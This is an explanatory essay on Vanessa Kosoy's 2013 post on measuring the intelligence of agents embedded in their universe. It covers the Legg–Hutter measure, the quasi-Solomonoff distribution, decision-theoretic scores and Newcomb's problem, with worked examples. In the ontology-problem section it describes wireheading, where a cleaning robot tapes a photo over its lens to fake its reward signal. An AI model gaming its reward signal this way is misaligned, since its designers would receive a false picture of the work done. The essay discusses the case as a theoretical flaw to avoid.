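# Squark's "Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories" (2013): scoring the intelligence of an agent that is part of its universe

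## The Legg–Hutter measure and the five faults the post listed

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* is a short technical essay on measuring an agent's intelligence mathematically. Vanessa Kosoy posted it under the pseudonym Squark on 6 April 2013 to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. On a sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, Squark claims authorship of "Forecasting using incomplete models", a paper published under Kosoy's name. Kosoy works on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. As of 2025 Kosoy was directing AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, and working towards a doctorate at the Technion in Haifa.

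Most of the essay concerns a problem with the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence, which treats the agent as something outside the world it acts on. Any real agent is a physical part of the world and can break. Kosoy proposed a definition that puts the agent inside the world. Choosing the agent's program then becomes a decision like any other, so which agent is the most intelligent depends on which of several rival theories of rational decision is used.

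### How the measure works

Kosoy started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for a formal, objective concept of intelligence that would fit any system, whatever its senses, goals or hardware. Ideally, it would also be usable as a test.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent A and an environment V take turns. In cycle i the agent emits an action aᵢ and receives an observation oᵢ. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The agent is a rule that determines the next action from the history so far, and the environment is a rule, possibly a random one, that determines the next observation from the history. Each observation includes a number uᵢ, the reward, and the agent's utility U is the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … of these rewards. Legg and Hutter admitted only environments in which this sum never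 exceeds 1, to keep it finite. The set-up is the one used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a reward signal.

The scheme does not depend on the reward channel because, as Kosoy pointed out, U can be any function of the whole history of actions and observations. The chess program's U might be 1 for a win in under thirty moves, 0.5 for a slower win and 0 otherwise. Another LessWrong post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, raised the same possibility, and its author also disliked the bound on total reward.

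An agent may do well in one environment and badly in the next, so the measure is an average over all the environments a computer could simulate. An average needs weights, and these come from the Solomonoff distribution, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Fix a universal computer, the reference machine, and feed it a program written by coin flips. A given program of L bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the chance of the world it computes. (The program need not output the world's probabilities outright. Kosoy's version only requires a sequence of lower bounds that converges on them.) With K(V) for the length of the shortest program that computes V, the score is

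I(A) = Σ 2^(−K(V)) · E[U(A, V)],

where the sum runs over all computable environments V and E[U(A, V)] is the utility that A can expect in V.

Suppose there are only three environments and each action is either 0 or 1. One agent always plays 1. The other loses a tenth of the available reward in every environment because it first experiments to learn which actions are rewarded.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | "Always 1" earns | The learner earns |
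|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays for playing 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| pays for playing 0 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| pays for the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 … | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

"Always 1" scores 1/4 + 0 + 1/64, or about 0.266. The learner scores 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32), or about 0.309, so it ranks as more intelligent. But the ranking depends on the weights. If the second and third programs had been 8 and 10 bits long, "always 1" would have won by about 0.250 to 0.229. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so a different machine can reverse the ranking of two modest agents. A commenter under the post similarly objected that the choice of environments has a large effect on the score, and that humans evolved for the kinds of environment found on one planet. Kosoy's answer relies on the new distribution introduced in the next section.

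The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. After every observation, AIXI discards the programs whose output disagrees with the history and weights the rest by 2 to the power of minus their length. It then works out the expected utility of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for telling which programs will ever produce their next output.

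### Five faults

Kosoy called the first fault the efficiency problem. The definition sets no limit on the computation an agent may use, and the score depends only on which actions follow which histories. A chess player that searched every possible game to the end before each move would get full credit for its play, although no physical machine could finish the search. Even uncomputable rules get full credit, and one of them, AIXI, gets the highest score although nobody could build it. The measure is therefore little help to someone who wants to know which of two programs on a laptop is more intelligent.

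The duality problem shaped the rest of the project. In the formula, A and V are separate objects that exchange messages, and nothing that happens in V can modify A. The problem is also called the anvil problem, after a stock example in which an AIXI-like agent sees no special harm in dropping an anvil on its own head. If a robot's controller chip melts in cycle 500, an environment program can imitate part of the disaster by ignoring every later action and giving no reward, but in the formula A still emits action 501, with its reasoning intact. The formula also cannot represent an accident that leaves the robot running but rewires its chip so that it reasons badly or pursues something else. An AI designed this way would be certain, before seeing any evidence, that nobody can tamper with its mind.

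The same commenter listed seven works on formal measures of intelligence that build on Legg and Hutter. Kosoy already knew two of them and replied that none seemed to address duality. The problem later became known as naturalized induction. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), an interview from nine years after the post, discusses a newer approach to the problem under that name.

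Kosoy also objected that Legg and Hutter's utility function, U, depends on actions and observations, whereas people who build a machine usually care about the world behind the observations. Kosoy called this the ontology problem and credited the name to a user called pengvado. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot let U count the camera frames that show a clean floor. A sufficiently capable robot could score perfectly by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Researchers call this wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that stands for success and neglects what the signal was meant to track. Kosoy argued that a highly intelligent agent in Legg and Hutter's sense would be inclined to wirehead if its U were constructed naively.

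Kosoy marked the remaining two faults as original observations. One is the degeneracy problem, which arises when U can be any function. If U is the fraction of cycles in which the agent plays 0, a program that always prints 0 is optimal. It ties with AIXI even though it has no model of anything. Few people would call it intelligent, so a high score for a given U does not guarantee the abilities the word normally implies, such as modelling the outside world. Kosoy suggested that it may make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without fixing U in advance.

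The original reward version seems to avoid this problem, because each environment determines which actions are rewarded and a constant agent fails in many environments. Kosoy called the escape superficial without elaborating. The three-environment example gives one reason to doubt it, since "always 1" beat the learner there too when the weight was concentrated on a single simple environment.

The verifiability problem is that the Legg–Hutter score can't be measured with a limited amount of computation. To estimate it, one would draw environment programs at random and simulate them, and the programs may run for any length of time. Kosoy argued that a limited measurement must be possible, because a definition of intelligence that describes the real world ought to fit humans, whose intelligence came from natural selection. Selection can only favour what makes a detectable difference, and nature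 has, as far as anyone knows, limited computing resources.

The expected running time is infinite. The busy beaver function B(n), the longest time that any n-bit program runs before halting, grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The program that runs for this long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it alone adds 2⁻ⁿ · B(n) to the expected running time, and this term grows without limit as n increases.

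The second half of this argument is solid, but the first half is easier to dispute. Natural selection acted on organisms living in one world, whose physics ran anyway, and those with more descendants became more common. It never estimated an average over all computable worlds. Evolution's success therefore implies that some signal requiring little computation correlated with intelligence closely enough for selection to act on it, and that signal could differ greatly from I(A). A defender of Kosoy's argument can answer that this gap is the problem with I(A), because if people use "intelligence" to mean what evolution produced, a good definition should stay close to whatever selection could act on.

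Kosoy suggested in a side note that the correct measure might be easy to compute, while finding an agent that scores at the human level might be infeasible for any short program with modest resources. The P versus NP question similarly asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If finding intelligent agents is that hard, evolution should have failed almost everywhere, and its success on Earth would need an anthropic explanation. The explanation would be that creatures able to ask why evolution succeeded exist only where the improbable search did succeed.

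Kosoy thought that engineers would then be unable to build an AI without using the human brain as a template in some sense, and that there would be a physical limit on constructing intelligent agents. This limit might rule out "foom", the scenario in which an AI improves itself explosively. The post does not estimate how likely any of this is.

### Two repairs already on offer

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed remedies for the efficiency and duality problems. Kosoy came across their proposals through posts by Anja, another LessWrong user.

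The efficiency repair is the simpler one. It uses a fixed computing machine M that outputs an action at regular intervals, say by exposing the contents of one register, and receives an observation in another register just as regularly. When M runs a program Q, the two together behave like an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, A(Q), with a score I(A(Q)). Slowness lowers a program's score, because the machine reads the action register on schedule whether or not the calculation has finished. Q*(n) is the highest-scoring program of at most n bits. Such a program exists because the number of candidates is finite (about two million for n = 20). Kosoy thought Q*(n) was uncomputable in general, as one would expect, since each candidate's score is an average over every computable world.

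This leaves duality where it was, because M is as unbreakable as A. Orseau and Ring's remedy there is to drop the division between agent and environment altogether. The whole universe becomes one random process that moves from state to state under a probability rule ρ. The agent is a number Q that primes the process, and its intelligence is the utility one can expect from the history that follows:

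I(Q) = E[U | the process starts from Q].

Q might encode the memory of a computer that controls a robot, or the pattern in a patch of cells in a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change by fixed local rules). If the robot's memory is erased in a later state of the process, the agent no longer exists, and U reflects any resulting loss.

Kosoy accepted this as a fix for the unphysical split but found the framework too general unless something constrains ρ. For example, if ρ makes the number 7 always lead to a universe of maximal utility, then 7 is the most intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter used the Solomonoff distribution to prevent this, but Orseau and Ring's general framework has no equivalent constraint until someone specifies which processes count and how much weight each gets. Kosoy proposed the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, which adjusts the Solomonoff distribution to favour worlds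 that fit what the designer already knows.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to decide

When the agent is inside the universe, Q is a feature of the world that someone or something has selected. Kosoy's examples were a programmer choosing a robot's code and, more loosely, natural selection "choosing" human DNA. Scoring Q then means scoring a decision, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that. LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ*, last updated ten days before Kosoy's post, introduced the field, and a separate entry covered Newcomb's problem and the decision procedures proposed in response to it.

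In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The small one holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only the large box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the player chooses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by the utility an agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that option. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent that learns it has taken only the large box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If it learns it has taken both, it should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so an agent following EDT takes only the large box. The usual objection is that EDT favors an option for being evidence of a good outcome even when choosing it does nothing to cause that outcome.

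Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by what would happen if someone imposed it from outside without changing the past. Because the contents of the boxes are already fixed, taking both adds $1,000 whatever the chance that the large box is full. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, treats the player as a procedure that the predictor can also work through. It rates each option by what would follow logically if the procedure produced that output, both in the prediction and in the actual choice, so it takes one box. "Updateless" means that the rating uses the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything. This matters if the large box is transparent and the predictor fills it only for players who would leave the small box even after seeing the million. An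 EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about what the large box contains, and so the predictor seldom fills the box for it. A UDT agent leaves the small box and usually finds the large one full. UDT had no settled mathematical form in 2013, and Kosoy's post was partly an attempt to supply one.

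## Placing the agent in the universe and scoring it two ways

Kosoy's construction begins with a universe Y that passes through a sequence of states υ₁, υ₂, υ₃ and so on. Each state must be a natural number so that the Solomonoff distribution applies. This requirement rules out little. If Y consists of a computing machine M and the observations it receives, one number can encode everything in M's memory and registers. A cellular automaton also qualifies if all but finitely many of its cells are in a fixed "vacuum" state.

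The agent will be part of Y, but the plain Solomonoff distribution over Y includes many worlds in which M's hardware follows no useful rules. Nobody can write sensible code for a machine without assuming something about how it works. Kosoy put these assumptions into the tentative model D, then adjusted the distribution as if someone had watched the universe behave according to D for a time t. The result is the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. How the adjustment works in detail depends on what kind of model D is.

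### Three kinds of model

A constraint model D only separates admissible changes of state from inadmissible ones. The smallest useful one describes just the machine M. M's memory must change according to its instruction set, while the register that receives observations may change in any way. The quasi-Solomonoff distribution is the Solomonoff distribution conditional on every change up to time t being admissible. For deterministic worlds, this means deleting the hypotheses that violate D by time t and rescaling the rest.

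Suppose there are only three hypotheses, with programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 when rescaled to sum to 1.

| Hypothesis | Length | No evidence for D (t = 0) | t = 100 | t = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M breaks its rules at step 5 | 2 bits | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| M always obeys its rules | 3 bits | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1 |
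| M obeys until step 1,000, then melts | 4 bits | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 |

The simplest hypothesis starts as the most probable but is eliminated once t passes 5. At t = 100, the world in which M melts still has a third of the probability. The construction deals with the duality problem by using D to constrain only what happens before the agent appears at time t, so anything that could damage the agent during its life remains possible. The cut-off is abrupt, though. At t = 100, a world that violates D at step 99 is eliminated, while one that violates it at step 101 keeps its full weight. Kosoy replaced this cut-off with a gradual one in 2014.

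A complete model gives a probability for every possible next state, given the whole history. D generates the history up to time t, and the Solomonoff distribution then predicts later states from that history. Kosoy intended such a model to solve the ontology problem as well, because U can depend on anything D describes. If D includes the floor and the dirt on it, the cleaning robot's U can count clean floor, and taping a photograph over the lens does not increase U.

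The third kind, a dynamics model D, gives the probability of the next state from a fixed number of preceding states. It applies the same rule at all times and does not specify how the universe began. Kosoy constructs the quasi-Solomonoff distribution using two universes. The first is drawn from the Solomonoff distribution, and the second starts from the first one's opening states and then follows D. The quasi-Solomonoff distribution keeps only the cases in which the two universes agree up to time t.

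When D involves chance, this recipe can favor a universe that doesn't behave as D describes. Suppose that under D, a lamp is on at each step with probability 0.9. A universe where the lamp is always on agrees with the D-universe at each step with probability 0.9. A universe where the lamp flickers exactly as D describes agrees with probability only 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, because two independent random lamps often differ. After 50 steps, the always-on universe has gained a factor of about 100 over the one in which D is exactly right. A complete model avoids this because D generates the early history, and the first dark step rules out the always-on universe.

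### Creating an agent as a decision

The paper represents the agent as a property q(υₜ) of the state at time t, such as the program in M's memory at that moment. Q is the value of this property.

From what the post calls the meta-level point of view, the programmer or evolution chooses Q, and Q's score is the value of that decision. The metric therefore applies the decision theory to the creation of the agent. The agent itself doesn't have to reason by that theory or any other, and a table of fixed responses could in principle get a high score.

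The EDT score is the expected utility of the universe given that Q turns up in it at time t. Reconstructed from the post's verbal definition, the formula is

I_EDT(Q) = E[U | q(υₜ) = Q],

with the expectation taken over the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. Kosoy described it in the same terms in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a follow-up from February 2014.

For the CDT score, Kosoy imagined a "divine intervention" that changes q(υₜ) into Q regardless of what came before. The universe runs normally until time t, something outside physics writes Q into the machine, and the universe runs on from there. In reconstructed form,

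I_CDT(Q) = E[U | do(q(υₜ) := Q)],

where "do" marks a value that someone imposes, as opposed to one that the universe produced.

The scores differ only in what Q implies about the past. Conditioning on Q raises the probability of worlds that tend to produce Q, while inserting Q leaves the probabilities of all worlds unchanged. In Orseau and Ring's proposal, Q primes the process from the start, so there is no earlier history that Q could be evidence about. Kosoy's agent appears partway through, so the two decision theories can give different scores.

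*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) later extended both theories to an embedded agent that acts repeatedly. CDT has one natural extension and EDT has two, because an EDT agent can update its beliefs on either its next action or its entire policy. Kosoy's EDT score is closer to the entire-policy version, because Q determines how the agent responds to whatever it later observes.

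### Pink unicorns

The post objects only briefly to the EDT score, on the grounds that it gives more weight to universes in which Q is likely. Kosoy gave an example later that month. Suppose a program is very likely to exist in universes that contain pink unicorns, perhaps because the unicorns like it, and that pink unicorns bring very high utility. The program then gets a high score without doing anything intelligent.

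This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. It has two possible worlds, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a unicorn world with probability 0.1, and two programs, an able one (Q1) and a dull one (Q2).

| | Plain world (0.9) | Unicorn world (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Q1 arises | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance that Q2 arises | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Utility if Q1 exists | 0.6 | 1 |
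| Utility if Q2 exists | 0.3 | 1 |

Q1 arises in the plain world with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and in the unicorn world with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Its EDT score is therefore

(0.891 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 1) / 0.892 ≈ 0.60.

For Q2 the corresponding probabilities are 0.009 and 0.099, so its score is

(0.009 × 0.3 + 0.099 × 1) / 0.108 ≈ 0.94.

The dull program, Q2, scores much higher, although it does no better than the able one in any world. Conditioning on Q2 raises the probability of unicorns from 10% to about 92%, and the utility comes from the unicorns. With the other numbers unchanged, Q2 scores higher whenever the prior probability of the unicorn world is above about 0.75%.

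The CDT score keeps the weights of the two worlds at 0.9 and 0.1. Q1 gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 and Q2 gets 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, so Q1 ranks above Q2, which is the sensible order.

One could attribute the EDT result to D. A programmer who has just written Q2 knows that unicorns had nothing to do with its origin. If D described the programmer well enough that each program was equally likely to arise in both worlds, conditioning on Q would not change the probability of unicorns, and the EDT scores would also be 0.64 and 0.37. Kosoy considered this reading but thought it impractical to put a model of the programmer into D, and looked for a generic substitute.

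The CDT score has the opposite weakness. If the program arose without anyone choosing it, its existence is evidence about the world, and an agent that finds itself running Q2 would be right to expect unicorns. Kosoy complained that CDT-intelligent agents can deduce nothing about the universe from their own properties, because they treat themselves as the product of a miracle. Evolved agents are an awkward case for this score, since an animal's body contains a good deal of information about the environment that shaped it.

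*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) continues work on agents that treat their own behaviour as evidence. It examines a version of AIXI that explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations. The paper reaches both positive and negative results about this direct way of embedding AIXI, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail.

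### Boxes filled before the agent exists

The post's objection to the CDT score uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor, Ω, places utility in two boxes before time t. Let the first box hold 0.9 if Ω predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always holds 0.1. Program O takes only the first box, and program T takes both.

Let p be the probability, before anyone inserts a program, that Ω predicted one-boxing. The intervention at time t can't alter boxes that are already full or empty, so

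I_CDT(O) = 0.9p and I_CDT(T) = 0.9p + 0.1.

Under the CDT score, O gets 0.18 and T gets 0.28 if p is 0.2. If p is 0.95, they get 0.855 and 0.955. T, the two-boxer, leads by 0.1 for every p, so the agent that CDT ranks as most intelligent takes both boxes even when it knows that Ω predicted its decision. Under the EDT score, with an Ω that is right 99% of the time, O gets 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and T gets 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.109.

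The result changes if Ω waits until after time t and makes its prediction by reading the program in M's memory. Inserting O now causes Ω to fill the first box, and inserting T causes Ω to leave it empty. With the same accuracy, the CDT scores become 0.891 and 0.109, matching the EDT scores. A CDT-intelligent agent therefore takes one box if the predictor examined it after time t and both boxes if the predictor made its prediction earlier, even if both predictors are equally accurate.

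This is awkward because t also expresses how much evidence there is for D. A designer who raises t to express more confidence in the hardware also moves the moment of insertion, which changes which Newcomb problems the best agent handles well. Kosoy responded by looking for a score based on UDT.

### Does the reference machine matter?

Both scores also need prior probabilities, like the 0.9 for the plain world, and these depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had warned that no universal machine is canonical and that the choice can significantly affect test results. When a commenter quoted this warning under *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy replied that the machine's role "asymptotically vanishes in the tail of the Solomonoff distribution". The tail consists of the long programs. A more complex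 D takes more bits to specify, so the worlds that fit it lie further out in the tail.

The reply is correct about program lengths. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. This difference matters less for longer programs, since ten bits is half the length of a 20-bit program but a tiny fraction of a million-bit one.

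But the scores depend on probabilities, and the difference in those does not shrink. Suppose two worlds both fit D. On one machine their programs are 1,000,000 and 1,000,010 bits long, and on another machine the lengths are swapped. The lengths have changed by one part in 100,000, but the odds have gone from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first world to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second. A more complex D adds about the same number of bits to both programs, and these cancel out of the odds. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), changing machines multiplies the normalised weight of any environment by at most 4ᶜ. This limit is the same for short and long programs, and for c = 10 it is about a million.

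The reply can be read more charitably. Kosoy described the quasi-Solomonoff distribution as the Solomonoff distribution updated on a period of observation, and observations tend to bring different priors together. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the standard argument. Any two Solomonoff priors assign probability zero to the same events, so a classic theorem implies that their predictions almost surely converge as both are updated on the same growing sequence of data.

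However, the theorem concerns observers who see the whole sequence, and a constraint model provides much less. Suppose M's sensor always reads 0 in one world and always reads 1 in another, and M obeys its rules in both. Both worlds pass the test for every t, so if one machine gives them odds of 2 to 1 and another gives 1 to 2, the disagreement never narrows. Making D more detailed can help by describing what the sensor receives, but the result then depends on the designer's assumptions, and the arbitrary choice has moved from the machine into D.

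The order of choices matters too. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that convergence results fix two machines first and then let the data grow. If the data are fixed first, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to them "can be literally anything". Kosoy's designer is in this second situation, with a particular D and a finite t, and must still choose the machine.

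Neth adds that Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, so a practical system needs a computable approximation, and every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. (One can construct such a sequence by always choosing as the next bit the one the prior makes less likely, given the bits so far.) Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they will converge, and more shared evidence may even increase their disagreement. This matters for Kosoy's project because the post suggested making intelligence measurable by replacing the Solomonoff distribution with something that allows efficient induction.

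The choice of universal machine affects agents' scores more than it affects prediction. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any chosen environment there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the entire Legg–Hutter score. The machine runs the chosen environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Every other environment's program starts with a long run of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000.

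This trick still works after conditioning on a constraint model. The favoured environment can obey D until time t and from then on give utility 1 if the machine contains the dull program Q2 and 0 if it contains Q1. After conditioning, this environment still has nearly all the probability, so Q2 gets a CDT score close to 1.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far such reversals can go. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, a prior can give heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An AIXI that starts with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward, ε, from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never collects evidence against that environment, so the convergence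 of its predictions doesn't protect it.

Leike and Hutter concluded that an AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine defines the measure. They also found that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the top score on some machine. For ε = 0.001, that machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Requiring the number of extra bits to be small in both directions would limit the bias, but as Leike and Hutter observed, someone then has to choose which machine the others are compared with.

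These are worst cases, and ordinary choices may behave much better. Legg and Veness tested this by sampling random environment programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random output. They compared an agent that acts at random, several simple learning programs and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent lowest and MC-AIXI highest. The results were qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of observation and reward. They acknowledged that they had tested only variants of a single machine, but it was also the first machine they had tried.

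The experiment gives some support to Kosoy's practical advice to put as much knowledge as possible into D and keep the reference machine as simple as possible. Kosoy preferred the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for defining functions, to a Turing machine. Legg and Veness had suggested that a complex reference machine, if used, should resemble the real world. Kosoy instead puts knowledge of the real world in D, where a designer can state it openly. Kosoy admitted that the advice still relies on intuition about which machines are simple, and Neth argues that a strange enough language makes strange hypotheses look simple.

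Kosoy's later view of the original measure is close to the critics'. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists dependence on the universal machine as a major limitation of the Legg–Hutter measure. A theorem limits this dependence for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a given output, but Kosoy noted that the Legg–Hutter measure has no counterpart except in the asymptotic case where the measure itself approaches zero, which Kosoy called "pretty meaningless". The remark does not mention the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, but the 2013 reply relied on the same sort of limit.

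Newer theories of embedded agents still depend on an arbitrary choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the Solomonoff distribution to avoid an arbitrary prior, but acknowledges that this introduces an arbitrary reference machine. Its main theorem on the subject avoids the problem because it holds for every reference machine. It shows that the distribution includes universes in which agent and environment resemble each other to an arbitrarily high degree. Kosoy's scores were meant to rank particular programs, and the ranking of two programs is not guaranteed to be the same for every machine.

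## The updateless criterion and the revisions that followed

On any reference machine, the EDT score credits a program with unicorns it did not cause, and the CDT score favours an agent that takes both of Ω's boxes. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy tried to avoid both results with a criterion based on UDT, which treats the physics of the universe as known and limits the time available for working out its consequences. The laws and the random events already settle which program appears at time t, so learning Q only supplies the answer to an unfinished calculation. Not knowing that answer is logical uncertainty.

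### A predictor with limited time

The construction describes a universe by two inputs, a program R that computes the universe's transition probabilities and a list η of random numbers that fixes the outcome of every chance event. Together, R and η determine the whole history, including Q and U.

A program called U_T receives R and η, runs for at most T steps and estimates U. Among all programs that meet the time limit, it is the one with the smallest mean squared error under the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. A second predictor, U*_T, is defined the same way but also receives Q. The gain from being told Q, reconstructed from Kosoy's description, is

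u(Q, T) = E[U*_T(R, η, Q) − U_T(R, η) | q(υₜ) = Q].

Suppose Ω fills its boxes before time t and never makes a mistake, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer are equally likely to arise. As before, the first box holds 0.9 or nothing and the second holds 0.1.

| Running time T | Estimate without Q | Told "one-boxer" | Told "two-boxer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
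| Very long | 0.9 or 0.1, whichever is true | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With a very short T, neither predictor has time to use its inputs. With a very long T, the uninformed predictor can find Q by simulating the universe. The gain is therefore zero at both extremes, and for the one-boxer it reaches 0.4 in between. Kosoy called the time at which the gain peaks T*. At T*, the predictor doesn't have enough time to compute which program will appear, but given the program, it can compute what follows for U.

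The peak gain looks like a natural score, but Kosoy doubted that comparing it between programs made sense. The post instead gives a condition for Q to be "maximally UDT-intelligent". In the universes that produce Q, no other program may get a higher estimate at T*. In reconstructed form,

Q = argmax over Q′ of E[U*_T*(R, η, Q′) | q(υₜ) = Q].

The condition is self-referential because Q must be the best choice given that the universe is of the sort that produces Q. The one-boxer meets it by 0.9 to 0.1. The dull program in the unicorn example fails it. If the predictor at T* can tell the two worlds apart but can't tell which program will arise, the dull program's estimate is about 0.94, and substituting the able program in the same universes raises it to about 0.97. The unicorns exist with either program, so they no longer favour the dull one.

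A program either meets the condition or doesn't, so the condition can't rank two programs that fail it. Kosoy also had no proof that any program meets it, and listed whether one exists as an important question for further work. The degeneracy and verifiability problems were still unsolved. For the verifiability problem, Kosoy suggested using the distribution closest to Solomonoff's within a limit on computing resources, but was not convinced that this was conceptually right.

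The post does not discuss two further gaps in its definitions. The first is that T* is not well defined when learning Q is bad news. The two-boxer's gain is 0 for a very short T, −0.4 for an intermediate T and 0 for a very long T, so it is largest at the two extremes. At the short extreme every program gets 0.5, and the two-boxer passes by tying with every other program. Defining T* by the largest change in either direction would fix this example, because the two-boxer would then be scored at the intermediate T, where it loses 0.1 to 0.9.

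The other gap concerns programs that the universe does not produce. U*_T is chosen for its accuracy when given the true Q, but the condition also gives it a false Q′, and errors on false inputs don't count against it. If it can quickly detect that Q′ does not match R and η, it can output 1 or 0 without losing accuracy, so two equally accurate predictors may rank the programs differently. The time limit helps, since a predictor that can't detect the mismatch has to treat Q′ as true, but the definition doesn't guarantee that every mismatch is hard to detect.

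### The metatickle metric

Kosoy tried a different approach on 19 April 2013, less than two weeks after the original post, modelled on the "metatickle" defence of EDT. In the simpler "tickle" defence, an agent that already knows the urge behind its choice learns nothing more about the world from the choice. Kosoy's equivalent is to assume in advance that something made the agent intelligent, so the agent's existence is no longer evidence for unicorns.

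In place of a model of the programmer, Kosoy added a generic process that optimises for intelligence with strength β. Worlds that tend to produce intelligent agents gain weight. A formula that fits the description is

P_β(R) = P(R) · exp(β · E_R[I(Q)]) / Z,

where P(R) is the world's quasi-Solomonoff weight, E_R is the average within that world and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The score is then

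I(Q) = E_β[U | q(υₜ) = Q].

Each line depends on the other, so the metric is a function I that satisfies both. Kosoy hoped that a fixed-point theorem would show that a solution exists, and perhaps that it is unique, but had not tried to prove this.

Kosoy expected the unicorn effect to disappear as β grows, because a highly intelligent program's origin would be complicated to explain without a real optimiser. The self-reference does not guarantee this. With β = 50 and the earlier unicorn numbers, the equations above have at least two solutions. In the first, the unicorn world has almost no weight, and the able and dull programs score 0.60 and 0.30. In the second, the unicorn world has more than 99% of the weight, and they score about 0.85 and 1.00. The unicorns give the dull program a high score, which makes the unicorn world look like the work of an optimiser, and the extra weight this adds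 keeps the score high. This example has only two worlds, and Kosoy's argument relies on simple worlds that contain a real optimiser, but the argument would still need a way to rule out the second solution.

The metatickle metric also favours two-boxers when Ω predicts by modelling the optimising process. As under the CDT score, taking both boxes earns 0.1 more whatever Ω expects, so in the only stable outcome the process produces two-boxers and Ω leaves the first box empty.

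Kosoy defended this result. A one-boxer could arise only by a fluke that Ω had not foreseen, so it would find the first box empty. The process was also meant to maximise intelligence, not utility. If Ω paid agents for being unintelligent, nobody would find it paradoxical that intelligent ones earned less.

The usual reply to this defence is that Newcomb's problem rewards a decision regardless of how the agent reaches it, so it does not discriminate against a way of thinking. Kosoy answered that Q itself is the decision from the process's point of view. The argument is coherent, but it accepts the behaviour that had counted against the CDT score. The metric still has an advantage over CDT because the agent can learn about the world from its own properties. It favours one-boxers when Ω fills the boxes after time t.

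### Reasoning until a contradiction appears

Kosoy returned to UDT in February 2014. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* calls the 2013 use of UDT unsatisfactory, without saying why, and replaces the time-limited predictor with probabilities for mathematical statements. Another user, Benja, had already proposed essentially the same method.

A fair coin toss decides whether each statement in a formal system is called true. If the result contains a contradiction of length d or less, all the coins are tossed again. The probability of a statement at depth d is the chance that it is called true in a result with no such contradiction.

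The three statements Y, "Y implies X", and X have eight possible combinations of truth values. If the only contradiction short enough to count is the one in which Y and "Y implies X" are true but X is false, seven combinations remain. X is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.57. The probability of a provable statement eventually reaches 1 as d grows, while that of a statement too long to appear in any contradiction of length d stays at 1/2.

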